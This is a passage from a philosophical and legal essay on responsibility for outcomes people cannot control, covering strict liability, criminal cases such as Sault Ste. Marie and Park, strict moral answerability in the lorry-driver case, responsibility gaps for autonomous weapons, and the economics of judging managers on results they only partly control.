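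Adams uses the same fact about human beings to defend holding employers responsible for injuries at work, including those that workers cause themselves through a moment's carelessness. Everyone slips up from time to time, and the employer's project is usually what gives a slip serious consequences. He takes another case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A city removes hazardous waste, takes reasonable precautions, and warns vulnerable people to stay indoors. One man forgets the warning, exercises outside and damages his lungs. Scanlon calls him fully responsible for what happens to him. Adams accepts that the man can't accuse anyone else of fault, but thinks the city ought to help him, because its project made ordinary forgetfulness much more dangerous and it has far more money than he does.

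Honoré goes further and suggests that a whole system of responsibility for outcomes, in which people are in effect forced to bet on their own choices, need not be unfair to those who are likely to win overall. Adams doubts this, because in most bets one side wins what the other loses, but a dormitory that opens late can be bad for everyone. He also thinks that forcing people to make large bets can be unjust even if the odds are fair. If a government made every household stake its home on a coin toss, people could certainly complain about having to play.

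This matters for people who have little choice about taking a risk. A nurse who lives far from any bus route has to drive to work, and under strict liability one unlucky accident might cost her everything she owns. Insurance makes the bet much smaller, because she pays a modest amount each year and the insurer pays for the accident. Adams thinks such trades are fair and that responsible people should often take part in them. Without insurance, Honoré's argument is much weaker for her than for the farmer.

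### How often to take the risk

The economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, set fairness aside and compared the two rules by how well they encourage people to reduce losses from accidents. People can do this by taking more care or by doing the dangerous thing less often. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care never has to pay, so she has no reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to go for a drive on a whim. Under strict liability, she pays for any harm she causes, so she will go only if the trip is worth more to her than the damages she expects to pay.

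In Shavell's model, someone takes an amount of care *x* and engages in an activity to an extent *y*. The activity is worth *a*(*x*, *y*) to him, and each unit of it causes an expected loss of *l*(*x*) to strangers. The net benefit to society is

*W* = *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* · *l*(*x*)

Under strict liability, the injurer has to pay for the losses, so the choice that is best for him also maximizes *W*. Under negligence, he takes the care that courts require and so pays nothing for accidents. He then continues the activity until one more unit would be worth nothing to him, even though he should stop once one more unit is worth less than the harm it could be expected to cause.

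Suppose a firm moves explosives through a town by lorry, and each run is worth £10,000 to the firm. Even with due care, each run has a 1 per cent chance of an explosion that does £1.5 million of damage to houses, so the expected harm is £15,000. Under negligence the firm keeps running the lorries, and society loses £5,000 per run on average. Under strict liability the firm would expect to pay £15,000 to earn £10,000, so it stops. If a run were worth £20,000, the firm would continue, pay £15,000 on average, and keep £5,000.

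Some runs will probably be worth more than others. Suppose that the firm could make five in a week.

| Run | Worth to the firm | Expected harm | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 15 | Goes | Goes |
| Tuesday | 30 | 15 | Goes | Goes |
| Wednesday | 20 | 15 | Goes | Goes |
| Thursday | 10 | 15 | Goes | Cancelled |
| Friday | 4 | 15 | Goes | Cancelled |

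With all five runs, the firm gains 104 and the expected damage to the town is 75, for a net gain of 29. With three runs, the firm gains 90 and the expected damage is 45, for a net gain of 45.

The firm was already taking all due care, so it has no more control over explosions under strict liability than under negligence, but it does control how many lorries it sends. A responsibility to prevent every explosion would exceed its ability, whereas a responsibility to pay for explosions on the runs it chooses to make can satisfy the consistency rule, provided that the firm has the money.

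That proviso matters because a firm that owns only 500 can't lose more than that in an explosion. It expects to pay 5 per run, so it will make Thursday's run after all, and if there is an explosion, its victims will get a third of what they are owed. If the law requires full insurance and the premium reflects the risk, the firm pays about 15 per run and again cancels Thursday's run.

Some people and firms can't stop the activity that causes the harm. A water company may have a legal duty to supply a town, so it can't avoid burst pipes by closing down. Shavell's argument still has some force here, because the company's prices can include the cost of the damage. In his example, taxi drivers who have to pay for injured pedestrians raise their fares, and their customers take fewer rides. But a price rise won't reduce water use much if people need the water, and then the best reason to make the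 company pay is probably Honoré's.

Victims can also choose how often to expose themselves to danger. If drivers pay for every accident in which the pedestrian took care, pedestrians have no reason to consider accident losses when they decide how far to walk. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, because each would have to bear the whole loss. He thinks this helps explain why courts use strict liability for wild animals and unusually dangerous activities, where the victims are living ordinary lives that nobody should want to discourage.

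Courts could try to extend negligence to the amount of activity, but they would then have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the usual legal compromise, which applies strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. A common activity can still be dangerous. But his 1980 model leaves out the cost of lawyers and courts, people's dislike of risk, and who ends up richer or poorer. Any of these could outweigh the gain from cancelling a few runs.

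### Choice, prediction and coercion

*Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a dissertation about liability for defective products, argues that strict liability fails to respect people as beings who make choices when it gives them duties they can't reasonably be expected to fulfil, so that they can't predict whether they will be liable. This objection is weak in the case of the explosives firm, which can't predict which lorry will explode but knows that about one run in a hundred will, and can decide whether to accept the cost. The objection is much stronger when nobody could have known of the danger. A firm that sells a new material with an undiscovered risk can't include that risk in its price, and making it pay afterwards won't have helped it decide whether to sell the material.

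In *Strict Moral Liability*, Capes (2019) argues that strict liability exists in morality as well as in law. In his example, Phyllis breaks a plate in a shop when her nephew's unexpected antics distract her for a moment. Capes thinks she may be entirely blameless, and that people like her can still owe something to those whose property they damage.

Capes doesn't think causing harm is always enough, though. If a mob boss forces a man at gunpoint to punch a stranger, it seems wrong to Capes that both should owe the stranger similar compensation. The lawyer Richard Epstein disagrees about the law, and would let the victim claim from the man who threw the punch, who could then claim from the boss. Honoré's condition supports Capes here, because the man who threw the punch didn't choose to enter the situation and had nothing to gain from it except his own safety.

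### Software and the manufacturer's control

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, combines strict liability with limits based on control. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Lawyers had long argued about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

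In general, a manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. This makes sense for a ladder, since the manufacturer has no influence over what the buyer does to it. But a manufacturer can change a heating controller in someone's house by sending it new software. Under the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, or if it authorises someone else's changes. The manufacturer can therefore be liable for a defect that a later update introduced, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

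Suppose criminals find a flaw in the controller two years after the sale, switch off the heating in winter, and the pipes burst. The manufacturer may have to pay if it never supplied a repair for the flaw. If it supplied one and the owner didn't install it, the manufacturer shouldn't be liable on that ground, because the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, treat installation as beyond its control. The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer had control of the product. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence answers the dissertation's objection about unpredictable dangers, but it leaves the loss with the victim, who could not have predicted the danger either.

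The new rules apply to products that manufacturers put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

### Punishment and the power to prevent

When an explosion destroys a house, somebody has to bear the loss, and compensation only decides who. A criminal conviction adds another loss, and usually public condemnation, so courts have been more reluctant to convict people who could not have prevented the harm than to make them pay compensation.

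The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) is a leading judgment on the subject. The Ontario city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. The company buried springs and piled rubbish on top until the heap came within twenty feet of a creek and polluted it. After the company was convicted, prosecutors charged the city under the same law, which allowed fines of up to $5,000 for a first offence, and up to $10,000 or a year in prison for later ones. Four lower courts had disagreed about whether prosecutors needed to prove that the city had a guilty mind.

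Justice Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the choice between proving a guilty mind and ignoring fault altogether. He divided offences into three classes:

- For true crimes, prosecutors must prove a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.
- For offences of *strict liability*, they need to prove only the forbidden act, but the accused escapes conviction by showing that she probably took all reasonable care.
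- For offences of *absolute liability*, the accused can't escape by showing that she was free of fault. Courts should put an offence in this class only if the legislature has made its intention clear.

Dickson put pollution in the middle class of offences, which he called "strict liability". This is closer to negligence than to the farmer's liability for her tank, except that the accused has to prove that she took care. *Strict Responsibility, Moral and Criminal* (Duff, 2009) calls this arrangement strict responsibility, because the accused has to answer for the act but can still avoid liability. Duff gives the English law on drugs as an example. Courts could once convict someone who had no reason to suspect that the substance in his possession was a banned drug. The accused now has a defence if he can prove that he didn't believe or suspect this and had no reason to.

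Defenders of absolute liability argued that it made people more careful and saved courts much work. Dickson replied that it punishes the morally innocent, and he doubted that someone who already took every reasonable precaution would take more. Shavell's argument suggests that such a person could do less of the activity instead. But an operator who has to pay for the damage already has an incentive to do less, so creating that incentive is a poor reason to convict her as well.

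Under the judgment's test of control, a defendant is also responsible for pollution if it "can and should control the activity at the point where pollution occurs". A householder who pays a firm to collect his rubbish probably doesn't meet this test if the firm tips it into a river. A city does, because it can supervise its contractors through contracts or by-laws, and hiring a contractor doesn't remove its responsibility. Dickson quoted an English judge, Devlin, who said that punishing a man for the act of someone he can't reasonably be expected to influence or control amounts to "pouncing on the most convenient victim". The Supreme Court ordered a new trial so that the city could try to show it had taken reasonable care.

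A driver named Hickey fared worse in another Ontario case. He believed his speedometer, which a police test at the scene showed wasn't working properly. One court set his conviction aside, but the Court of Appeal restored it because it considered speeding an offence of absolute liability. Even so, Hickey had some control, since he could have had the speedometer tested or driven more slowly.

The Roman legal maxim *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, that nobody is bound to do the impossible, is similar to "ought implies can". Strict civil liability can be consistent with the maxim if it imposes only a duty to pay, but a criminal law violates it if it forbids an event and convicts people who could not have avoided it.

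The American case of John Park shows how demanding a law can be without imposing liability for harm that could not be prevented. Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Government inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year. They warned the company, but in 1972 there were still rodents in Baltimore. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said that he had relied on dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive, but the jury convicted him, and the trial court fined him $250.

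In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors didn't have to show that Park had done anything wrong himself, only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. The Court spoke of officers who have power "commensurate" with their responsibility, the same word the US Navy uses for a captain's authority. It required the highest standard of foresight and vigilance but accepted that the law doesn't demand what is objectively impossible. An officer may therefore claim that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

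In theory, the American defence limits officers' responsibility to what they can control, but it protects them less than the Canadian one. Suppose an executive inspects every warehouse, hires good managers and pays for pest control, but rats get in through a drain. In Canada, she would have a defence if she had done all that was reasonable. Under the American rule, she might still be guilty if she could have had the drain sealed.

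Park himself was not that careful. The trouble in Philadelphia had already given him reason to doubt his subordinates' system, so by Goodin's standard he should have changed it.

### Guilt without fault

In *Faultless Guilt*, Amy Sepinwall (2016) attacks the principle that people deserve blame and punishment only if they are at fault, and would remove the requirement of control altogether in some cases. American law already has exceptions to the principle. If a bank robber's gun goes off by accident and kills someone, for example, a court can convict the getaway driver of murder. Most scholars who defend such rules appeal to deterrence or other practical benefits, and supporters of the fault principle reply that the rules are unjust. Sepinwall thinks instead that some people who are not at fault deserve to be punished.

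On her view, a relationship with the wrongdoer can be enough to justify blame. Parents should sometimes be blamed for their children's wrongs, even if they brought them up well. Executives should sometimes be blamed, and perhaps punished, for their corporation's crimes, even if they took no part in them. She says explicitly that it doesn't matter if they could not have prevented the crimes. She distinguishes this from strict criminal liability, which people usually justify by public welfare, and from vicarious criminal liability, which they justify by something the defendant did wrong. One of her aims is to make it possible to prosecute bank executives over the financial crisis.

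Her account does capture something about families. If a young man kills someone, we don't expect his mother to react as she would to a stranger's crime, and we might think badly of her if she said only that it wasn't her fault. Sepinwall holds that people in the mother's position ought to feel guilt, and that others sometimes have reason to blame them too.

The philosopher David Enoch takes the opposite view, which Sepinwall quotes to reject it. He believes that nobody can be morally responsible for something simply because of a relationship with someone else who is. He can also explain the mother's reaction without saying that she deserves blame. Just as Adams accepts a share in the responsibility for Hiroshima without blaming himself, the mother could write to the victim's family, help them if she can, and grieve for what her son did. If the family wanted her to go to prison for it, they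 would need a further reason.

The case for punishing executives is weaker in one way, because they usually join a company for a salary and can resign, so they aren't related to it as a mother is to her son. They also have power and profits that the mother lacks, but these support other conclusions. Honoré's argument about gains could justify taking back an executive's bonus, since the bonus came from the same risks as the losses. The rule in Park's case already covers executives who had the power to stop a crime and didn't use it.

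Sepinwall's theory makes the most difference to an executive who had no power to prevent the crime. Devlin would probably have called him a convenient victim. Sepinwall can reply that convenience is irrelevant because he deserves his punishment, but that holds only if a relationship alone can make someone deserve it. A court shouldn't send him to prison on that basis without a reason that would also persuade someone who has never felt guilty for another person's crime.

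## Answerability and blame without fault

A person who could not have prevented a harm may still owe somebody an explanation for it, even if nobody should blame or punish him. Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own, has become the standard case. Suppose he was rested and sober, and the child ran into the road too late for anyone to stop. Williams thought the driver could rightly feel *agent-regret*. Anyone who saw the accident would be sorry the child had died, but the driver would also wish his own driving had played no part in it. If he put the death down to bad luck and drove on to his next delivery, most people would be appalled.

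Tannenbaum (2018), in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, describes a real driver in this position, Darin Strauss. He was driving carefully, within the speed limit, when a student from his school who was cycling beside the road suddenly turned into his lane. He hit and killed her. Her parents at first thought he wasn't to blame but later sued him, and the students at his school took sides. He suffered for decades. Tannenbaum suspects that people blamed Strauss because they sensed he was more than a cause of the death and knew no other way to say so.

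Strauss's suffering doesn't prove he was responsible, any more than Kittay's feelings proved she was responsible for what happened to her parents before she was born. But unlike Kittay, he had done something, since he was driving the car.

### The Lorry Driver Paradox

In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener builds a puzzle on Williams's case. He calls it the Lorry Driver Paradox, and it consists of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, makes it the starting point of a book. The list below is a reconstruction of the conflict, not Kiener's own wording:

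1. The driver owes the child's parents an apology and some account of what happened.
2. A person can owe an apology for something only if he is morally responsible for it.
3. A person isn't morally responsible for a harm that he could neither foresee nor prevent and that didn't come from any fault of his.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that the driver is responsible for the death, and claim 3 implies that he isn't. Many philosophers would keep claim 3. In a talk also called *Strict Moral Answerability*, Kiener gives their reasons: the driver couldn't have foreseen the accident, couldn't prevent it when it happened, and showed no other flaw. Kiener thinks the driver is still responsible, because answerability is a kind of responsibility and can be strict.

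According to Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Drivers have a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians. The lorry driver fulfilled this duty but still hit a child, so he has to answer to the parents.

Kiener borrows an argument from Gardner, who thinks that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver failed to keep the child safe, so he should do the next best thing, which is to acknowledge his part in the death, explain what he did to avoid it, and assure the parents that he respects them and their child. If he refuses, he shows disrespect and hurts them again.

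The argument doesn't carry over easily, because the father didn't do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took all the care that his duty required. Kiener replies that the driver fell short in another sense, because his precautions to keep pedestrians safe failed. That is a rather thin sense of falling short. But Kiener claims only to have found the best explanation of what the driver should do after the accident, and he has good evidence that the driver should do something, since we would think badly of the driver if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

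*Strict Moral Answerability* ends with a reply to the charge that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. The charge makes sense on David Shoemaker's account, in which people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver doesn't endorse any reason for hitting pedestrians and has no grounds for driving differently in future, so Shoemaker concludes that the driver isn't answerable.

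There is no contradiction on Kiener's definition. A person is answerable if others can sensibly ask for her reasons, and she is sometimes obliged to give them. The driver had no reason for hitting the child, but he had reasons for taking that road at that speed and can explain them. If the facts are clear, it may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. He owes the parents this explanation even if they have read it in a police report, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

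A critic could accept all this and still say that a duty to explain isn't real moral responsibility. Kiener answers by asking what other kind anyone would need once people reliably answer for the harm they cause. He also leaves room for blame, since the parents can blame the driver if the explanation reveals that he was looking at his phone.

Strict answerability respects "ought implies can", because the lorry driver can now do everything it requires of him. But it conflicts with any rule that people have to answer only for results they could have avoided. It also applies to people who had no guidance control by Fischer's test, because Kiener counts contributing to a harm as causing it. If the three people who poured a substance into the lake had a duty to guard against poisoning it, each would have to answer for the poisoning and could not excuse herself by pointing to the other two.

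### Brian's bonfire and the criminal court

Duff, who introduced the idea that moral responsibility as answerability can be strict, begins with smaller accidents. In one, Brian burns Hilda's copy of *Time* on his bonfire because he reasonably thinks it is his own. Once Hilda knows this, she shouldn't blame him. But she can expect him to explain and apologise, and she would rightly be annoyed if he expressed only the regret that any visitor might feel. For Duff, Brian admits responsibility by offering his excuse, but he avoids blame.

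Duff thinks Brian has to answer for burning Hilda's magazine because he had good reason not to burn it. He had that reason whether or not he knew the magazine was hers. Likewise, someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin has a reason not to drink it. Gardner would call hurting people a basic kind of wrongdoing, even without fault, but Duff finds it odd to say that Brian did wrong when his explanation shows that he didn't.

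Duff still requires a minimum of control. If a gang seizes David and throws him at a window, David broke it only in the sense that his foot went through it, and he has nothing to answer for. Johnson's driver, who ran a stop sign during a heart attack, is probably in the same position. The lorry driver is different because he was acting throughout, and the child would have lived if he had taken another road. For Duff, a person can be answerable for an outcome she could not have foreseen, but only if she could have made a difference to it.

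If prosecutors charged Brian with criminal damage, they would have to prove that he burned the magazine intentionally or recklessly before he had anything to answer for in court. Duff gives the familiar reason that it is more important to avoid convicting the innocent than to convict all the guilty. He adds that merely causing harm doesn't create a presumption that someone has committed a public wrong. If Brian refuses to explain himself to Hilda, she can criticise him, but if a court could demand an explanation on the same evidence, his silence might lead to his conviction.

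Duff allows two kinds of exception. Shopkeepers and factory owners choose to do things that put other people at risk, so the law can require them to keep records of their precautions and to produce some evidence of care when someone gets hurt. And if a man penetrates someone who is asleep and she later says she didn't consent, he has to offer evidence that he reasonably believed she did, because her being asleep gave him reason to think he might be committing rape. Duff objects to a section of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 that can require a person to show why he had an article merely because the circumstances look suspicious.

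A lorry driver who has killed a child should explain himself to the parents, but he shouldn't have to prove his innocence at a trial just because the child is dead.

### Repair without wrongdoing

Tannenbaum thinks that a faultless driver owes repair as well as an explanation. She calls an action morally inadequate if the person who did it has something to make up for and someone to make it up to, which can happen without wrongdoing. In one example, Mary promises to collect a neighbour from the airport and leaves in good time, but she forgets that roadworks have started on her route. She is so late that the neighbour takes an expensive taxi. Mary isn't careless, and she has remembered such things before. Tannenbaum says Mary neither satisfied nor violated her obligation, but simply failed. Mary should apologise herself, even if a friend has already explained everything.

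Strauss didn't fail in any obligation, because he had no way of knowing that he should avoid that road. Tannenbaum finds it inadequate that he aimed, as every driver should, to drive without harming anyone and didn't succeed, although he would have if he had driven a little faster or slower. She compares him to a tennis player who does nothing wrong but loses the point when an unforeseeable gust of wind carries a good shot out of court.

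The comparison explains why Strauss's drive was unsuccessful, but it explains less well why he owes anyone anything, since the tennis player doesn't have to make up for a lost point. Tannenbaum can reply that Strauss's aim concerned other people, and that the death damaged his relationship with the girl's family.

Her test may also include too many people. In a story by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a woman comes home and turns on the light, and a bizarre electrical fault kills her neighbour. Tannenbaum agrees that the woman wasn't negligent. But the woman presumably had the aim of not harming her neighbours, and she would have achieved it by leaving the light off, so the test seems to imply that she owes repair. Kiener's condition at least raises the question whether turning on a light obliges someone to guard against electrocuting people next door. This is a good question because drivers, unlike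 people turning on lights, know that they are doing something dangerous.

### Whether the parents may blame him

*Blameworthiness Without Culpability* defends a more radical view, on which people can sometimes be blameworthy for an accident because they played a part in it, even if they did nothing wrong. Other people can't see our intentions, and much of what we do depends on things we don't control, so blame often starts a conversation. In such cases, the person often needs to show concern for how her action has affected someone else's life, rather than admit wrongdoing. The manuscript calls this associative responsibility.

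Duff can explain the parents' anger without concluding that the driver is blameworthy, even though angry parents sometimes want concern more than a confession. If Hilda says "Look what you did!" accusingly, she invites Brian to explain himself, and once he has, she should stop accusing him. The parents too may suspect the driver until they know what happened. If they go on blaming him after they know he couldn't have stopped, we can understand their anger without thinking it deserved.

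Other philosophers think the driver is not responsible at first but should still respond. David Enoch thinks the driver can, and ought to, make himself responsible by an act of will. Adam Piovarchy thinks the parents can blame him if he treats the death as mere bad luck and rejects any new duties. Both views are close to Kiener's in practice because they give the parents similar options.

| View | Is the driver responsible for the death? | What the parents may demand |
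|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker | Not answerable for it | Nothing on the ground that he is answerable, though they may hope for sympathy and help |
| Piovarchy | Not by causing it alone | That he take the death seriously; they may blame him if he doesn't |
| Enoch | Not until he accepts responsibility | That he accept it, and then that he act accordingly |
| Duff | Yes | An explanation and an apology |
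| Kiener | Yes | An explanation from him in person, even if they know the facts |
| Tannenbaum | Yes | Repair, in whatever form suits the case |
| *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* | Yes, and blameworthy in a sense | An apology and a show of concern, but no confession of wrongdoing |

A kind driver might do the same things on any of these views, which disagree mainly about whether he owes them to the parents. If he does, the parents can release him. Parents who can't bear to hear from the man who killed their child can tell him so, and he should then leave them alone, however much he wants to apologise. If his letter were only an act of generosity, whether to send it would naturally be his decision. This is a good reason to prefer the views on which the parents have a right.

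The parents' right to an answer from the driver has limits. According to psychologists whom Tannenbaum cites, drivers who harm others without being at fault have a higher risk of post-traumatic stress disorder than drivers who were at fault. Such a driver may be able to manage only a letter, and the parents shouldn't be able to question him again every year.

### Accepting blame in advance

The lorry driver becomes responsible without agreeing to it. Some philosophers have asked whether a person can also become responsible for harm she won't control simply by agreeing to be. They have AI systems in mind, because there may be nobody with enough control or foresight to be responsible for what such a system does, a problem known as a *responsibility gap*.

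Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough military or political rank could accept responsibility in advance for everything that autonomous weapons do. They call this a "blank check". As a condition of her post, she would accept blame and punishment for the weapons' wrongs, even if her only connection with them was the agreement. Champagne and Tonkens argue that people already do something similar. A patient who consents to an operation accepts its risks, and someone who takes a university job accepts new duties to teach and do research.

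Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was at fault, people can blame her without her agreement, and if she wasn't, her agreement can't make blame appropriate. A person can't make it fitting for others to hate her by declaring that she deserves it. The comparison with medical consent fails for a similar reason. A patient may give up the right to complain if a known risk occurs, but nobody thinks the failed operation was his fault.

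Criminal law allows punishment without blame in some cases, so Champagne and Tonkens could fall back on strict liability. Kiener thinks this doesn't help them either. Strict liability offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, and the liability normally falls on those who gain most from the danger. Killing people who are trying to surrender is a war crime, and the commander isn't the one who gains most from the weapons. She has also agreed without knowing what she will have to answer for, and she can't change her mind while she holds the post. Giving her more freedom to refuse would make the arrangement fairer, but if she refused, the responsibility gap would remain.

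The explosives firm in Shavell's model also accepts costs in advance, but it can estimate them, include them in its prices and pay them with money. The commander can't estimate how many people a new weapon will wrongly kill, and she would lose her liberty and reputation.

### Taking on an obligation to answer

Kiener thinks that people can take on answerability at will, though not liability to blame. He compares this to making a promise. David Owens argues that promises bind us because people have an interest in authority over what others are obliged to do. Kiener adds that people who have been harmed have an interest in being owed an explanation and in deciding whether to insist on it. Those involved in the harm have an interest in being able to meet this need. Kiener concludes that they therefore have the power to make themselves answerable by saying that they are.

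People can use this power after the harm as well as before it, but only if they helped to develop or use the AI system. If an unconnected official announced that he took responsibility for a robot's killings, the victims' families might feel insulted or suspect him of protecting someone else. Taking responsibility is usually generous, but Kiener thinks it can be obligatory if the harm is severe and no one else can meaningfully do so.

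It's not obvious that an interest can create a power. Kiener himself says that his neighbour's interest in his being obliged to paint the neighbour's house doesn't oblige him to do it. He uses this example to show that victims' interests can't make anyone answerable unless somebody volunteers. But a critic could ask why the same interests would give anyone a special power to become answerable. Kiener's best reply is that this power is no stranger than the power to promise, and that nobody could reasonably object to a rule allowing it, since it would burden only people who chose to use it.

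His later work makes the power less important, because if strict answerability exists, anyone who helped cause a harm she had a duty to guard against already has to answer for it. After an accident with an AI system, there may be dozens of such people. Kiener thinks it is impractical to question them all and unfair to pick out a few. Someone who steps forward gives others permission to question her first, which removes the unfairness.

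### A commander under pressure to sign

Suppose a colonel's unit is about to receive autonomous weapons. A general tells her to sign a form or lose her command, and she signs. Three months later, one of the weapons fires on surrendering soldiers. She had tested it properly and set every limit the manual required, but it had a flaw nobody knew about.

If the form forces her to accept blame and punishment, it fails by Champagne and Tonkens's own standard, because they want the officer to accept "willingly and freely". She was already a colonel, so it doesn't help much for the general to say that nobody has to be one. He also has a motive for pressing her, since her signature might discourage people from asking why he sent the weapons. Even without any pressure, the form would do no good. A court could already punish her if she had skipped a test, so the form makes a difference only when she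 is innocent.

Now suppose the form says only that she will answer to the families of the dead. Kiener models the power on promising and on a patient's consent, so if a threat can invalidate those, it can presumably invalidate this undertaking too. But that matters little here, because she sent the weapon out and had a duty to guard against its killing people who were surrendering. On Kiener's later view, she therefore owes the families an answer whether she signed or not. She can tell them what limits she set, why she trusted the weapon and what she did after the killings, though she can't tell them why it fired and needn't pretend to know.

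The general can't use her signature to avoid their questions. He decided to send the weapons and pressed her to take charge of them, so he has to answer for both. According to Kiener's view, the form would have no effect if the weapon belonged to another unit and she had nothing to do with it, even if she had signed gladly.

Pressure could do more harm later, when she has to speak. If prosecutors can use what she tells the families, her lawyer will advise her to say nothing. Duff's distinction suggests a way to avoid this. The army could ask her for an explanation and agree not to use it in court. Prosecutors would still have to prove from other evidence that she had committed a crime.

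## Whether accountability for uncontrolled results improves conduct

The general who pressed the colonel to sign the form could drop the claim that she would deserve blame and argue only that signing would make her more careful. Someone who must answer for everything a weapon does may test it more often, think of more ways it could go wrong, and press headquarters for the training she lacks. If so, that is a reason to give people more responsibility than control, whether or not it is fair to them. Strict liability works similarly when it leads an explosives firm to send fewer lorries. The colonel can't cut back in that way, so the general's argument depends on whether signing improves how she does the job.

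Economists and accountants have studied the same question for decades, mostly by asking how companies should judge and pay their managers.

### Judging managers on what they control

Accountants have a rule much like the engineers'. *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance* (Fischer, Burkert and Schäffer, 2011) defines the *controllability principle* as the rule that a company should evaluate managers only on things they control. Under it, a shop manager who sets the staff rota but not the rent should answer for wages but not rent. The principle limits how managers are judged afterwards, so it is closer to the engineers' clause about who had more control than to the nested sets.

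In 1979 Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell separately published a result that conflicts with the principle. They found that an employee's pay should depend on every outcome that could reveal something about what she did, including outcomes she can't affect. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written when Holmström shared the Nobel prize in economics, calls this the *informativeness principle*.

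If an ice-cream kiosk's sales fall by a fifth in July and the kiosk on the next beach also loses a fifth of its sales, the weather is probably the cause. If the other kiosk does well, the first kiosk's manager may have been opening late. The owner can therefore learn something about the manager's work from the other kiosk's sales, although the manager has no control over them. For the same reason, the Academy thinks it better to link a manager's pay to her firm's share price relative to those of similar firms than to the share price alone.

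This is a good objection to the accountants' principle, but it doesn't help the general. The owner looks at the other kiosk to avoid judging the manager on the weather, so she bears less bad luck than she would if the owner looked only at her own sales. But according to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, many companies pay their chief executives bonuses without comparing them with the rest of the industry, so oil executives do well whenever the price of oil rises. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan attribute this to poor governance.

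Accountants have debated the principle since at least Antle and Demski (1988), in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*. Later work has complicated both principles. Arya, Glover and Radhakrishnan (2007), in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, study cases where several control problems interact, as when two people develop ideas together and then each do related work alone. *A teaching note on the controllability “Principle” and performance measurement* adds that a measure can be informative about an employee's work and still be useless for judging her, for example when it covers only an intermediate step. If an owner pays a joiner per finished chair and bad parts slow her down, she already has a reason to cut the parts properly, so the owner may gain nothing by also scoring the parts.

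### How large a stake should be

Economists have a standard model of how much someone should gain or lose from a result that she only partly controls. She chooses an amount of effort *e*, and the result is

*x* = *e* + *ε*

where *ε* is luck, which averages zero, follows a bell curve and has variance *σ*². Effort costs her *e*²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. Her employer sees only the result, and pays her a fixed sum *s* plus a share *b* of it. To her, the job is worth

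*s* + *be* − *e*²/2 − *rb*²*σ*²/2

The last term is what she loses by not knowing what she will earn, and *r* measures how much she dislikes risk. Extra effort raises her expected pay at rate *b* and her burden at rate *e*, so she chooses *e* = *b*. Someone with a bigger stake therefore works harder, as the general expects.

The employer can adjust the fixed sum to divide the gains, so the best share is the one that makes the total gain as large as possible. With *e* = *b*, the total is

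*b* − *b*²/2 − *rσ*²*b*²/2

which is largest when

*b* = 1/(1 + *rσ*²)

The table gives three cases, assuming that she would earn nothing elsewhere and that the employer pays just enough for her to accept the job.

| *rσ*² | Best share (and effort) | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Fixed pay | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
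| 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

In the first row, either there is no luck or she doesn't mind it, so she keeps the whole result and pays the employer a fixed 0.5, much as a shopkeeper pays rent. As luck matters more, her share should shrink, but it never reaches zero. The Academy likewise says that pay in high-risk industries should lean towards a fixed salary.

If the employer in the last case gave her the whole result, she would work five times as hard. But the risk would cost her 2, turning the total gain of 0.1 into a loss of 1.5. So even if the general is right that heavier responsibility makes people try harder, imposing it could still be wrong.

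Reducing the luck in the measure would be better. Suppose the weather accounts for three quarters of the luck in the last row, and the owner can remove that part by looking at the other kiosk. *rσ*² then falls from 4 to 1, the best share rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the total gain rises to 0.25.

Control can also be weak because effort makes little difference. If each unit of effort adds only *k* to the result, the best share becomes

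*b* = *k*²/(*k*² + *rσ*²)

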